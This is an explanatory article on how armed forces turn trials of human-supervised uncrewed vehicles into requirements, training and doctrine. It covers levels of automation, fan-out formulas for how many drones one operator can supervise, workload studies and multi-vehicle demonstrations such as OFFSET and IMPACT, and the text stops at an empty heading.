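# How armed forces turn trials of supervised autonomous systems into requirements, units and doctrine

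## Supervisory control and the steps from trial to doctrine

An uncrewed vehicle is an aircraft, boat or ground vehicle with nobody aboard, but it still needs people, often several. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 analysis by the Washington research institute CSIS, describes a typical Ukrainian or Russian strike. Every drone has its own pilot, another person watches the sensor and electronic warfare feeds, an engineer prepares the payload, and a commander decides whether to strike. One small drone hitting one target takes three to six people, though CSIS presents this as the usual pattern and gives no count of missions.

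Laboratory results look very different. *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles* (Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini, 2010), a review for the US Army Research Laboratory, describes a 2007 experiment by Cummings and Guerlain in which participants directed missiles while being repeatedly interrupted by messages. Participants maintained their performance with up to 16 missiles each. Studies of air traffic controllers had found a similar limit of 17 aircraft. Other experiments found lower limits, particularly where the vehicles needed more manual control.

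People have long expected practice to catch up. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Autonomy Question* (2014) noted that squadrons of pilots and sensor operators ran the Reaper and the Global Hawk, two large US drones, and suggested this might change in five or ten years. Twelve years later, the CSIS account still describes a pilot for every drone, though these drones are much cheaper.

Part of the explanation is technical, since a vehicle that works in a laboratory may fail under jamming or in bad weather. The rest is institutional. A demonstration is a staged trial to show that a technology works and is useful. It does not give a force money, crews or written instructions, which other organisations have to supply.

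### What a supervisor does

In supervisory control, a person sets goals, monitors and intervenes while a machine carries out the actions. Much of the theory comes from Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. An early application was under water. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviews how people control remote vehicles and mechanical arms for search and recovery. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) explains the term by analogy with an office, where a manager gives general directions and the staff turn them into detailed actions, then summarize the results for the manager.

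Sheridan and Hennessy give a strict definition of supervisory control and a broad one. Under the strict definition, the computer closes the control loop itself. It senses what is happening, acts, senses the result and corrects, with only general authorisation from the person. The broad definition also covers a computer that turns a command into detailed steps, or condenses data for display, without acting on feedback. For example, an operator might draw a box on a map and tell an aircraft to search it. If the aircraft notices that the wind is pushing it off course and corrects, that is supervisory control in the strict sense. If the computer only converts the box into a list of turns and transmits them, someone else has to notice the wind. People watching a demonstration may be unable to tell which kind they are seeing. Sheridan and Hennessy point out that the supervisor may be unable to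 tell either, because everything reaches the supervisor through the computer.

The supervisor works in a cycle of five steps: planning, instructing the computer, monitoring it and making small adjustments, intervening when necessary, and learning from the result. Monitoring and adjusting go on from moment to moment, an intervention leads to new instructions after a longer interval, and learning changes the plan only after a long one. In *Automation*, Sheridan lists six functions because he counts diagnosing a problem separately from intervening in it. The distinction is useful when supervising several vehicles, because working out which one has gone wrong, and why, can take longer than fixing it.

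One supervisor with one computer can also serve many lower-level controllers, which Sheridan and Hennessy call "fanning out". Later researchers use "fan-out" to mean the number of vehicles one person can supervise with acceptable performance.

### Levels of automation

Machines vary widely in how much they do on their own, and Sheridan and Verplank's report is the usual starting point for ranking these differences. The table below follows the ten-level version that Chen and colleagues print. Its last column applies the scale to an imaginary aircraft that is looking for a missing truck, has searched one valley and must go somewhere else next.

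| Level | What the computer does | The search aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | The operator picks the next valley and flies there by hand |
| 2 | Offers all the alternatives | The screen lists every unsearched valley |
| 3 | Narrows the choice to a few | The screen lists the three most promising |
| 4 | Suggests one | The screen recommends one, and the operator enters the route |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | The operator presses "accept" and the aircraft goes |
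| 6 | Allows limited time for a veto, then acts | The aircraft goes in thirty seconds unless the operator stops it |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the person as necessary | The aircraft goes and reports where it is heading |
| 8 | Informs the person only if asked | The operator has to ask where it is heading |
| 9 | Informs the person only if its own rules call for it | The operator may or may not hear |
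| 10 | Makes all decisions and ignores the person | The aircraft searches alone and takes no instructions |

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting. A system can be highly automated at one stage and hardly at all at another, so a single number for its level of automation can be misleading. The search aircraft might fly its whole route unaided but still leave most of the labour to a person, who has to watch every minute of its video.

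The Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, went further and rejected the scale as a design tool. Its 2012 report, *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems*, called such levels counter-productive because they draw attention to the computer rather than to how computer and operator work together. They also imply that a vehicle stays at one level for a whole mission. In practice, the search aircraft might choose its own valleys over empty country but need approval for every move near an airport. The levels are still useful for describing one decision at one moment, but they make a poor specification for a vehicle.

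### Approving an action and being able to stop it

At level 5 the machine acts only if a person approves, whereas at level 6 it acts unless a person objects. A distracted operator therefore leaves the aircraft idle at level 5 but unsupervised at level 6. Writers on autonomous weapons describe the person who must approve as "in the loop" and the person who monitors the machine and can stop it as "on the loop".

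US policy draws a similar line for weapons. Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's rules on autonomy in weapon systems, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by ...". According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), this includes operator-supervised weapons, which a person can override. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) roughly equates semi-autonomous with "in the loop" and operator-supervised with "on the loop".

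The match is inexact because one approval can cover a group. A Just Security article describes a hypothetical brigade that sends a swarm, a large group of drones under common direction, against a particular tank formation that aerial reconnaissance detected 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover, and it is unclear whether the original approval still covers a lone tank that may not have belonged to the formation. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, and the article called for the update to settle such cases.

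A system's hardware also does not show how people supervise it. Anduril, an American defence company, markets its Altius drone with an operator "on the loop", but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must still make the final decision on each target. Just Security concludes that the drone's makers and users reportedly operate a potentially autonomous weapon as a semi-autonomous one. The choice of how to operate a system matters as much for crew numbers as its engineering does, because each required approval takes up some of a person's attention.

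### Workload and situation awareness

Workload is the demand that tasks place on a person's attention and effort. Chen and colleagues describe an experiment by Chen and Joyner (2009) in which participants found and fired at targets as gunners while handling a ground robot and answering messages from a crew. Doing all of this at once overloaded them, and their performance fell. When the robot could do more for itself, they could watch it and keep most of their attention on the gunnery. But at the highest levels of automation, supervisors only keep watch, and they grow complacent and miss things. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend a level of automation that leaves the work challenging but manageable. Distrust also adds to workload. Sheridan and Hennessy observe that operators who doubt a system spend extra time checking it and, past some point, prefer to do the job themselves.

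Situation awareness is knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. A supervisor cannot follow every event in a complex system, so Sheridan and Hennessy want the computer to show only the information needed for a decision, in an understandable form, with alerts and suggested actions. Automation hides detail, which is efficient in normal running. But when something breaks, the supervisor has to reconstruct what the machine was doing, and may have the authority to approve or stop an action without the knowledge to use it well. Manzey and colleagues (2008), whose work Chen and colleagues review, gave participants an automated aid for finding faults that was occasionally wrong. The aid improved performance overall, but about half the participants followed a wrong diagnosis, and those with the most automation did worse when they had to return to manual control.

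### Who does the work between the laboratory and the unit

Experiments like these end in a technical report. Several more organisations, each with its own kind of document, must then act before a unit works differently. The table shows how the United States usually divides this work; other countries use differently named bodies.

| Work | Who does it | What they produce |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Service laboratories, such as the Army Research Laboratory, and the universities and companies they fund | Technical reports and prototypes |
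| Requirements | Service staffs; the Joint Staff for needs that the services share | A requirement: an official statement of a capability the force needs, which can justify spending |
| Buying | Acquisition offices and programme managers | Acquisition plans, budget requests and contracts |
| Training | Service schools and training commands | Courses, standards and operator qualifications |
| Doctrine | Service doctrine centres; the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff for joint doctrine | Manuals and joint publications |

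The 2012 version of Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, set out much of this for autonomous weapons. It told the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff to assess requirements and publish joint doctrine. The under secretary then in charge of acquisition and technology set research priorities, and another under secretary oversaw training policy. The Army, Navy and Air Force had to develop their own concepts, doctrine, tactics and training. Commanders in the field reported operational needs through the Chairman. The Pentagon replaced that text in 2023 and has continued to reorganize the offices involved. In mid-2026, *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reported a new portfolio manager for uncrewed systems. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported that in December the department was still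 setting deadlines for the planned command.

Information can be lost whenever one of these documents is used to write the next. A laboratory report might record that one operator handled four aircraft in clear weather, with reliable radio links, after two days of practice. The requirement drawn from it might be only that one operator shall control four aircraft. The contract then repeats that number and the school plans its courses around it, though the people writing the contract and the courses haven't seen the conditions that made it possible. Researchers had seen an early form of this problem by 1983, when the workshop behind Sheridan and Hennessy's report brought nine experts together. One of the workshop's two questions was what designers need from researchers. The experts asked for principles and checklists for designers, and for lessons from operators to come back. That would help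 connect researchers with designers, but it leaves out the schools and the doctrine writers.

### Equipment is one of seven things

The US armed forces have a checklist for this problem called DOTMLPF, which stands for doctrine, organisation, training, materiel (equipment), leadership, personnel and facilities. Planners use it to ask what else must change for a new piece of equipment to be useful, and whether a change elsewhere would make the equipment unnecessary. Later versions add a second P for policy.

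A unit with four search aircraft and four crews might receive a control station that lets one soldier supervise all four aircraft. The station is the materiel. Doctrine has to set out what commanders can ask of one supervisor with four aircraft, and whose request comes first when two aircraft find something at once. The unit has to reorganise, perhaps from four crews flying together to one crew per shift. Training has to cover monitoring and recovery from failures as well as flying. Leaders who are used to telephoning the pilot of "their" aircraft must learn to give a goal and wait. Personnel staff have to decide what kind of soldier does this job, at what rank and with what promotion prospects. The unit also needs a room and a simulator. Without these other changes, all four crews will probably end up working at the station together.

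The Defense Science Board found in 2012 that most US deployments of uncrewed systems had answered urgent wartime needs, so the equipment reached the field without adequate support, training or ideas about how to use it. Proven functions such as automatic take-off and landing were underused. Troops improvised, often in ways that the requirement did not cover and the engineers had not foreseen. The board admired their ingenuity. Its account shows that equipment can arrive years before the doctrine for it, so the steps from trial to doctrine do not always happen in order.

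### Doctrine, policy, concepts and tactics

People often use "doctrine" for anything official that a force writes about fighting. The documents differ in what they can make anyone do.

The 2012 directive allowed human-supervised autonomous weapons to defend bases and crewed vehicles against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle, but not to select people as targets. Three senior officials had to approve uses outside the listed categories before development and again before fielding. Before fielding, they also had to confirm that operators had, and used, adequate training, tactics and doctrine. Only the Deputy Secretary of Defense could waive these conditions, except the legal review, and only for urgent military need. The directive did not cover unarmed vehicles, so the search aircraft could have reached its unit without these checks.

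A concept is a proposal about how a force might fight in future, perhaps with equipment it does not yet have. It is meant to guide experiments and may turn out to be wrong. Doctrine is a force's authorised written guidance on how it fights now; schools teach it and units train to it. Commanders can depart from doctrine, but not from policy, when their judgement of the situation calls for it. Tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs) are the detailed methods for a particular task, and units tend to revise them fastest.

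A concept might propose that one soldier supervise four of the search aircraft. Doctrine would describe how a battalion commander should use such a team, and procedures would cover what the soldier does with the other three aircraft when one finds the truck. If the unit later arms the aircraft, policy may require the soldier to select each target personally. The other three must then circle, or a second soldier must take them over, and the unit no longer has the ratio of soldiers to aircraft reported from the trial.

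## How many vehicles one person can supervise

Whether one soldier can supervise four aircraft depends mainly on how long the soldier can leave each aircraft alone and how long each one takes to deal with when it needs help. In the early 2000s, computer scientists at Brigham Young University who worked with ground robots combined these two times into a formula for fan-out, the number of robots one person can supervise. Researchers soon applied the formula to uncrewed aircraft and argued that it overestimated how many one person could supervise.

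### The basic formula

*Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) defines neglect time (NT) as the expected time a person can ignore a robot before its performance drops below a chosen threshold. Interaction time (IT) is the expected time the person must then spend on the robot to restore its performance.

Suppose a search aircraft flies acceptably for 120 seconds and then needs 20 seconds of attention, perhaps to choose the next valley. The operator deals with the first aircraft and leaves it. The next 120 seconds have room for six more interactions of 20 seconds, so the operator can look after six more aircraft before the first needs help again. Counting the first aircraft gives the "plus one":

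fan-out = NT / IT + 1 = 120 / 20 + 1 = 7

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, reach the same result from the share of a person's attention that one robot takes. Each search aircraft occupies the operator for 20 seconds in every 140, or one seventh of the time, so an operator at the calculated limit of seven aircraft has no spare time. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, cite several studies in which people who were busy more than 70% of the time performed significantly worse. Four search aircraft would keep the operator busy 57% of the time and five would take 71%, so a cautious planner would stop at four.

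The formula applies to identical vehicles with independent tasks. For a mixed team, Crandall and colleagues check separately that each vehicle's neglect time is long enough for the operator to deal with the others. Suppose the operator also has a ground robot that runs for only 40 seconds and then needs 15 seconds of attention. Two search aircraft take 40 seconds to service, so the operator can just keep up. A third aircraft would raise the servicing time to 60 seconds, and the robot would perform badly for 20 seconds in every round. The operator could return to the robot more often, but would then have to keep track of which vehicle was next instead of following a simple rota.

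Both times also depend on what counts as acceptable. If a commander wants the camera on the road at all times, the operator may have to check each aircraft every 30 seconds, and fan-out falls from seven to two. Olsen and Goodrich point out that slowing a robot down increases its neglect time, because it takes longer to reach the next obstacle. One person can then handle more robots, though each gets less done. They also note that people who distrust a robot intervene sooner, which shortens the neglect time measured in use even if the robot hasn't changed.

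### Adding waiting time

In the basic formula, vehicles never need help at the same moment and the operator always notices at once. Cummings and Mitchell describe three delays that occur in practice. An aircraft may wait in a queue while the operator deals with another. It waits during the interaction itself, while the operator works out the problem and decides what to do. It may also wait because the operator has lost situation awareness and doesn't realise that it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell keep the interaction delay inside IT and add the other two as waiting time (WT):

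fan-out = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

With 20 seconds of waiting, the limit in the search example becomes 120 / (20 + 20) + 1 = 4 aircraft. The added term penalizes lost time but doesn't describe an actual schedule, because the operator is busy with one aircraft while another queues, so some seconds are counted twice. Cummings and Mitchell call the result a more conservative upper limit and say explicitly that it does not accurately predict how many vehicles someone could control.

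In one experiment, 12 people, nine of them officers or officer cadets, each supervised four simulated aircraft attacking air defences. The aircraft took off with routes and targets already planned. Participants had to replan when something unexpected happened, and most also had to arm and fire the weapons. Each person used one of four displays. The first was a table of times and targets, and the second showed the same information as a timeline. The third also highlighted busy periods ahead and recommended changes to the schedule. With the fourth, the computer armed and fired the weapons unless the participant vetoed the action within 30 seconds. Everyone completed an easier session with seven replanning events and a harder one with 13.

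Unnoticed problems caused 63% of the waiting in the easier sessions and 72% in the harder ones. Some participants forgot to fire and left an aircraft circling, or let one fly into a threat area. Using data from the harder sessions, Cummings and Mitchell found that waiting lowered the estimated fan-out by 36% to 67%, depending on the display. The 36% drop was for the most automated display, so people lost track of aircraft even when the computer handled arming and firing and they were left with replanning and a veto.

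The display that recommended schedule changes did surprisingly badly. Its users became absorbed in fixing conflicts the computer predicted and neglected what was happening at the time. Cummings and Mitchell reported that these users were not effectively controlling their four aircraft.

Only three people used each display, and the simulation ran several times faster than real time, so the percentages should not be used directly in a staffing plan. The finding that lost awareness does more harm than queuing is more useful, because it suggests that a faster control panel would solve only part of the problem. Waiting tends to grow with the number of vehicles, and Olsen and Goodrich expect the effort of each interaction to grow too. A planner who measures these times with one aircraft will probably overestimate how many a person can handle.

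### Checking a calculated limit with pilots

In an experiment reported in *FleetScape*, Xu, Garcia and colleagues (2026) compared the formula's answer with what people could do. They built a mixed-reality headset display that shows drones over a miniature three-dimensional city. They used a version of the formula from Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out*, which divides activity time by interaction time. The two versions agree if activity time runs from the start of one interaction to the start of the next, because it then equals NT + IT.

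In early trials, replanning a drone's route took about 51 seconds, taking manual control about 38 seconds, and launching a recharged drone about 5 seconds. The average interaction, weighted by how often each type was needed, took 24.8 seconds. Each drone needed an interaction about every 263 seconds, so the calculated fan-out, the number of drones one person can supervise, was 10.6. Six experienced pilots then supervised simulated building inspections with 5, 10 and 15 drones, for seven minutes each.

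| Average result | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of drone status and safety (0 to 1) | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Workload rating (1 to 10) | 4.2 | 5.8 | 6.3 |
| Inspection points covered per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |

The experimenters measured awareness by pausing the simulation, hiding the display and asking questions such as how many drones had stopped and why. Most of the loss of awareness came between 5 and 10 drones, below the calculated limit, while output per drone had hardly changed. Total output kept rising, from about 198 points with 5 drones to about 480 with 15. Anyone judging the trial by inspections completed would have chosen 15 drones, even though the pilots knew much less about the state of each one. Output per drone may also have been lower at 15 because the site had only 532 points and the drones were running out of work.

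Xu and colleagues treat 10.6 drones as an upper limit and 5 to 10 as the practical range. One pilot called five comfortable and ten "pushing it", and said he would use 15 only in a simulator. The study used six pilots and a planned civilian task, so it provides little evidence about combat, where vehicles are likely to need help more often.

### Limits found in earlier experiments

*Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007) includes a meta-analysis of the largest numbers of vehicles that people had controlled effectively. It divides the work into three levels: keeping the aircraft stable, navigating, and managing the mission. All the studies had automated the first level, so they differ in the other two.

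| Simulated task | Navigation | Mission decisions | Most vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small drone, basic controls | Operator | Operator | 1 |
| Small drone with automated navigation | Operator approves | Operator | 2 |
| Small drone with automatic alerts | Operator | Operator approves | 2 |
| Drones with varying automation | Operator approves or can veto | Operator approves | 4 |
| Combat drones, computer proposes plans | Operator approves | Operator approves | 4 |
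| Combat drones attacking air defences | Operator approves | Operator chooses from a few options or approves one | 5 |
| Munitions searching a wide area | Computer alone | Operator approves or can veto | 8 |
| Air traffic control | Operator can veto | None | 11 |
| Tomahawk cruise missiles | Computer alone | Operator approves | 12 |

Operators who had to approve mission decisions and had some help with navigation could supervise at most four or five vehicles. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues attribute the higher figures, from 8 to 12, to letting the computer act unless the operator objects. Their table only partly supports this, because the Tomahawk operators still approved mission decisions. The missiles navigated themselves and flew one way at high speed, which left little time or fuel for a person to do more than change the target. The operator of a surveillance drone that circles a village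 for ten hours has far more to do.

The meta-analysis gives a limit of 12 for the Tomahawk experiment by Cummings and Guerlain, while Chen and colleagues give 16 for the same experiment. The figure of 12 is probably more reliable, because Cummings ran the experiment and also worked on the meta-analysis.

The comparison has other weaknesses. Every study used a simulator, and nearly all involved identical vehicles and an operator working alone. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues assigned the automation levels afterwards, from descriptions written for other purposes. The original experimenters generally relied on expert observers to judge whether performance was acceptable, so "effective" control may mean something different in each row. Control judged effective could also include serious mistakes. In one experiment with combat drones, people got used to accepting the computer's proposals, which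 were usually right, and attacked more objects that were not targets.

### Measuring workload

An operator may keep every vehicle above the threshold for half an hour and still be close to exhaustion, so experimenters measure workload as well as performance. The most common tool is a questionnaire, the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX). After a task, people rate its mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, and their own performance, effort and frustration. The original method weights the six ratings before combining them, but the "raw" version, which leaves out the weights, has become more common. *Bringing usability testing to the front lines*, a 2026 study of hospital pumps, uses the raw version.

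The scores are hard to compare between experiments. *MATB for assessing different mental workload levels* reviews a computer test that gives pilots several jobs at once. Across 19 articles, the average score was 25 out of 100 for easy versions and 63 for hard ones. But scores ranged from 10 to 56 for easy versions and from 45 to 77 for hard ones, so a score of 50 could come from either. People also experience the same task differently, and a rating given at the end can miss a short overload in the middle. *Validation of the Raw National Aeronautics and Space Administration Task Load Index*, which tested the questionnaire on patient monitoring, says that a true validation would compare the ratings with physical signs such as heart rate and pupil size.

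Sensors can record such signs throughout a task without interrupting it. Hamann, Kneffel and colleagues (2026), in *Examining physiological parameters of mental workload in the cockpit*, combined brain, heart and eye measurements from 14 airline pilots in a simulator, because each method has drawbacks. *Workload analysis of pilot steep turn maneuvers using SR20 aircraft*, a 2026 paper, describes earlier experiments on pilots' brain signals, most of them also in simulators. These experiments had 6 to 21 pilots, and software identified their mental state correctly about 75% to 86% of the time. At 80% accuracy, a system that checked an operator once a minute would be wrong about 12 times an hour. A sensor also cannot show whether a fast heartbeat comes from supervising a third aircraft, from the heat or from incoming fire.

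Analysts can use a task model to estimate workload before anyone builds the system. They list the tasks, estimate how long each takes and how often it occurs, and add up the demands on the operator. The fan-out formula is a very simple task model. Another common measure is utilisation, the share of time an operator is busy, but it can be misleading when someone loses track of a vehicle. Cummings and Mitchell counted awareness as lost when an aircraft needed help and the participant was doing nothing, but a utilisation figure would count that time as spare capacity. They could follow every mouse click, but couldn't tell when a person had finished switching mentally from one aircraft to another.

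*Cognitive state monitoring for neuroadaptive information visualization*, a 2026 review, notes that bored people also make more errors, so a low workload score is not always a good sign. A supervisor may go from boredom to overload within minutes, even if the average over the whole mission could look ideal.

### When the number of vehicles changes

The formulas give one number for a whole mission, but vehicles crash, run out of power or leave for other tasks. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026) tested how people react when the number of vehicles changes. Participants watched seven-second clips of simulated drones in four colours. One drone vanished from each clip, and participants had to name its colour and rate their workload from 1 to 7. In the first study, 16 people saw swarms of 4 to 20 drones that grew or shrank by two between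 clips, or stayed the same. In the second, 18 people saw swarms of 8 to 24 drones, with changes of up to 16.

After a small decrease in swarm size, people tended to report at least as much workload as when the swarm had been the smaller size all along. After a small increase, they tended to report the same workload or less. Accuracy barely changed. When the swarm changed by eight or more drones, these workload effects faded, but people became less accurate after increases and more accurate after decreases. Hunt and colleagues suggest that a large change makes people start afresh, and that designers could use one deliberately to clear leftover workload. The evidence for that is thin, and large increases also reduced accuracy.

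Participants only monitored and did not choose routes, fix faults or give orders, so the study doesn't show how many drones a person can command. Hunt and colleagues accept that software could do most of this monitoring in practice. The study does give some reason to doubt that an operator who loses two of twelve drones immediately feels less burdened, particularly if they must also find out what happened to the missing two.

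Controlling a swarm as a group could avoid the formula's limit, because one instruction would direct many vehicles. In *Fluidic Body* (2026), 17 people in virtual reality steered simulated robots by moving a hand through a virtual fluid that carried the swarm along. They worked faster and reported less workload than with an existing method. The experimenters expect the effort to stay the same in larger swarms, but they acknowledge that they have not shown this, having used 16 robots throughout. A larger field exercise gives some reason for caution. One person supervised 100 robots, but measured workload repeatedly crossed an overload threshold, according to *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating engineering and operations.

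### What a planner can use the formula for

No single ratio suits every mission, because the times in the formula change with the terrain, the display, the reliability of the vehicles and the required standard of performance. The best number may also be lower than the most a person can manage. In one simulation of combat drones that Cummings, Bruni and colleagues describe, performance fell significantly when one person supervised more than about five aircraft. Once the researchers accounted for fuel, missed targets and delays, the best number was between two and four. The law can set an even lower limit. US civil rules generally allow one person to fly only one small drone at a time without a waiver.

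The formula is still a quick way to reject an impossible plan. Even the version that leaves out waiting shows that one person cannot supervise ten of the search aircraft. A plan that passes this test may not work in practice, however. Cook and Smallman (2013), in *Human-Centered Command and Control of Future Autonomous Systems*, cited the limited success of earlier attempts to give Predator operators more aircraft as a reason for concern about future plans.

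A planner can also use it to compare improvements. The table below changes one time in the search example and leaves the others alone.

| Change | Fan-out without waiting | Fan-out with 20 seconds of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| None (NT 120 s, IT 20 s) | 7 | 4 |
| Interaction time halves to 10 s | 13 | 5 |
| Neglect time doubles to 240 s | 13 | 7 |
| Neglect time falls to 40 s | 3 | 2 |

If waiting is left out, a control panel that halves interaction time raises fan-out as much as an autopilot that doubles neglect time. With waiting included, the autopilot helps much more. Alerts that removed the waiting would also raise fan-out from four to seven, without any change to the aircraft. In practice these times affect one another, since a faster panel would probably shorten queues too. The table is therefore a guide to what a trial should measure next.

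The last row matters most for crew numbers. Bad weather or an unreliable radio link might cut neglect time to 40 seconds, and a unit needs enough operators for those periods too. With 20 seconds of waiting, eight search aircraft would need two operators in good conditions and four in bad conditions.

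## Demonstrations in which one operator directs many vehicles

Since the late 2000s, researchers have demonstrated systems in which one instruction makes several vehicles work together, so that a supervisor might handle more vehicles than the fan-out formula allows. The number of vehicles grew from four in 2009 to more than a hundred in 2021, though many were simulated.

### Calling a play

A play is a named, adjustable plan that an operator calls and several vehicles carry out. The operator chooses the goal and any limits, and delegates to software the job of working out which vehicle does what. The word comes from American football, where the quarterback calls a play and the other players already know where to run. Christopher Miller and colleagues described a "playbook" for teams of uncrewed vehicles in 2002.

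A US Army simulation compared three ways of attacking a target that one aircraft marked with a laser and another hit with a missile.

| Method | What the operator does |
|---|---|
| Separate tools | Arms the laser, marks the target, sends its coordinates to the armed aircraft, switches to that aircraft, arms the missile and fires |
| Scripts | Selects a script for the laser, switches aircraft, arms the missile and fires |
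| Play | Selects "Prosecute Target" and fires |

When people used plays, they reacted faster, did better on a second task and reported less workload. The play removed most of the steps, but the operator still had to fire the missile, so the time saved did not come from letting the machine decide to attack.

A play is easier to follow from start to finish in a system from OFFSET, a swarm programme run by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA. A team led by Raytheon BBN built the system to search mock towns. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) describes how the system's operator, the "swarm commander", uses a virtual-reality headset to view a miniature model of the town from above.

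To inspect the outside of a building, the commander points a hand controller at it and chooses "Surveil" from the menu that opens. This creates an order with the building already filled in, which the commander can send as it stands, adjust or cancel. The commander can also draw the search area by hand or name the aircraft to send. Naming the aircraft gives the most control but takes the longest.

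If the commander names no aircraft, software called the dispatcher picks them. It looks for aircraft that are near the building and have the right cameras, a set number facing forward to view the walls and one facing down to view the roof. Each aircraft then plans its own route, climbs above the rooftops, flies to the building and descends to look at it.

While the play runs, its aircraft share a colour in the headset and a marker shows their progress. Pointing at one aircraft brings up its battery level, radio link, current task and planned route. If an aircraft's battery runs low, another can take over without an order from the commander.

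Plans often go wrong because vehicles get in one another's way. A blocked aircraft first tries to find its own way out. If it stays stuck, the commander can call "Nudge", which makes it climb a little before planning a new route, or can stop it and send it elsewhere. A synthetic voice announces failures, such as "Surveil failed". The plan may also change after a play succeeds. For example, if an aircraft finds a clue to where an important target is hiding, the commander can call a new play to send others there.

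Planners can link many plays into a mission plan before the vehicles leave the ground. The commander then starts each phase with a signal. One OFFSET commander said this took little effort, but there was no real way to amend the plan once the mission had begun. The commander had to call new plays by hand to react to anything unexpected.

### Showing the machine's reasons

An operator can see from a planned route where an aircraft is going, but not why the software picked that aircraft or what the operator gives up by accepting the plan.

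The US Air Force Research Laboratory studied how one operator can direct many vehicles using a prototype control station called IMPACT. *Enabling human-autonomy teaming with multi-unmanned vehicle control interfaces* (Calhoun, Bartik and colleagues, 2021) describes a station where operators call plays by selecting icons. The station can present several courses of action for a play and shows the status of plays under way. The operator can control one vehicle by hand while others work automatically.

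An operator directing the search aircraft might have to choose between two plans for checking a reported truck. One sends the nearest aircraft, which takes four minutes but leaves a valley unwatched. The other sends an aircraft from farther away, which takes seven minutes but keeps the valley covered. An operator who sees both results can choose between them without knowing how the planner works, whereas one who sees only a recommended route has to trust it or work out the alternative.

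Allied IMPACT, the five-nation version of the station, added components to advise and brief the operator. *Autonomy Strategic Challenge Achievements at Autonomous Warrior 2018* (Pongracic, Bhaskara and colleagues, 2019) describes a "Recommender" that suggested where a threat was most likely to appear, using intelligence reports and its own simulations of how the threat might behave. Another component, "Narrative", briefed the operator through a virtual human presenter and, on request, explained a recommendation or plan and where the information behind it had come from.

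Giving explanations only on request saves the operator's attention, since nobody supervising 17 vehicles can study a justification for every movement. But the operator has to suspect a problem before asking, and may not question an aircraft that is following a plausible but wrong plan. Similarly, unnoticed problems caused most of the waiting in Cummings and Mitchell's experiment. Pongracic and colleagues report ratings for the whole system, so their results do not show how much the explanations helped.

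The need for explanation also depends on how much the machine may do before it needs human input. Some designers decide this in advance with a "working agreement", which sets a level of automation for each kind of task. A force can keep the same tasks and change the agreement as the software improves or operators come to trust it.

### NATO's 15 demonstrations

NATO's Human Factors and Medicine Panel set up a group, HFM-170, to study how people supervise uncrewed vehicles. The group was instructed to work together more closely and to hold more demonstrations and fewer discussions of research papers. In the introduction to the group's report, Draper and van Breda explain that NATO provided no extra resources and that members still had to pursue their own countries' research. The group therefore built its programme around the countries' own demonstrations.

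The group agreed on 15 demonstrations in eight countries. The United States hosted four, Canada three, and France and Sweden two each. Germany, the Netherlands, Portugal and the United Kingdom hosted one each. Members met about every six months for three years, usually around a demonstration in the host country. Many of the demonstrations used real vehicles. For each demonstration, the host said how much help it wanted and the other members said how much they could offer. Only one became fully joint, between the Netherlands and the United States.

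Some of the 15 demonstrations tested something other than one person directing many vehicles. In a Canadian demonstration, several people controlled a single aircraft, and the Dutch one compared ways of listening for targets through a remote vehicle. The 15 demonstrations show how widely NATO countries were working on the subject, but they do not amount to 15 successes for the same idea.

DELCON (Delegation Control of Multiple Unmanned Systems) was one of the American entries. At Fort Ord, California, in April 2009, an operator used plays and voice commands to supervise a real uncrewed helicopter, a real ground robot and two simulated aircraft. The helicopter and the robot coordinated the drop of a slung load. This proof of concept showed that plays could direct different kinds of real vehicle. A second test in 2011 used two real and two simulated aircraft, with plays for scouting a route,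 supporting a convoy and helping troops under fire.

Another American project, RoboLeader, put a software agent between the operator and a team of robots. In one experiment, participants had to surround a target with the robots. They reported significantly higher workload when they coordinated the robots themselves than when RoboLeader helped. Participants who often played video games did significantly better at surrounding the target and knew more about what was happening around the robots. A demonstration by a frequent gamer could therefore overstate how well other soldiers would do.

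A demonstration could also be one step in a longer process. *Multi-UAV Supervisory Control Interface Technology*, by Patzek, Zimmer and colleagues, describes a five-year US Air Force programme that began in 2007 and was also on the NATO list. Its engineers repeatedly designed a station for controlling several aircraft, tested it in simulation and in flight, and revised it. Mark Draper worked on that programme, helped write the NATO group's report and later worked on both IMPACT and Allied IMPACT, carrying some of the knowledge from one project to the next.

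### Allied IMPACT in Australia

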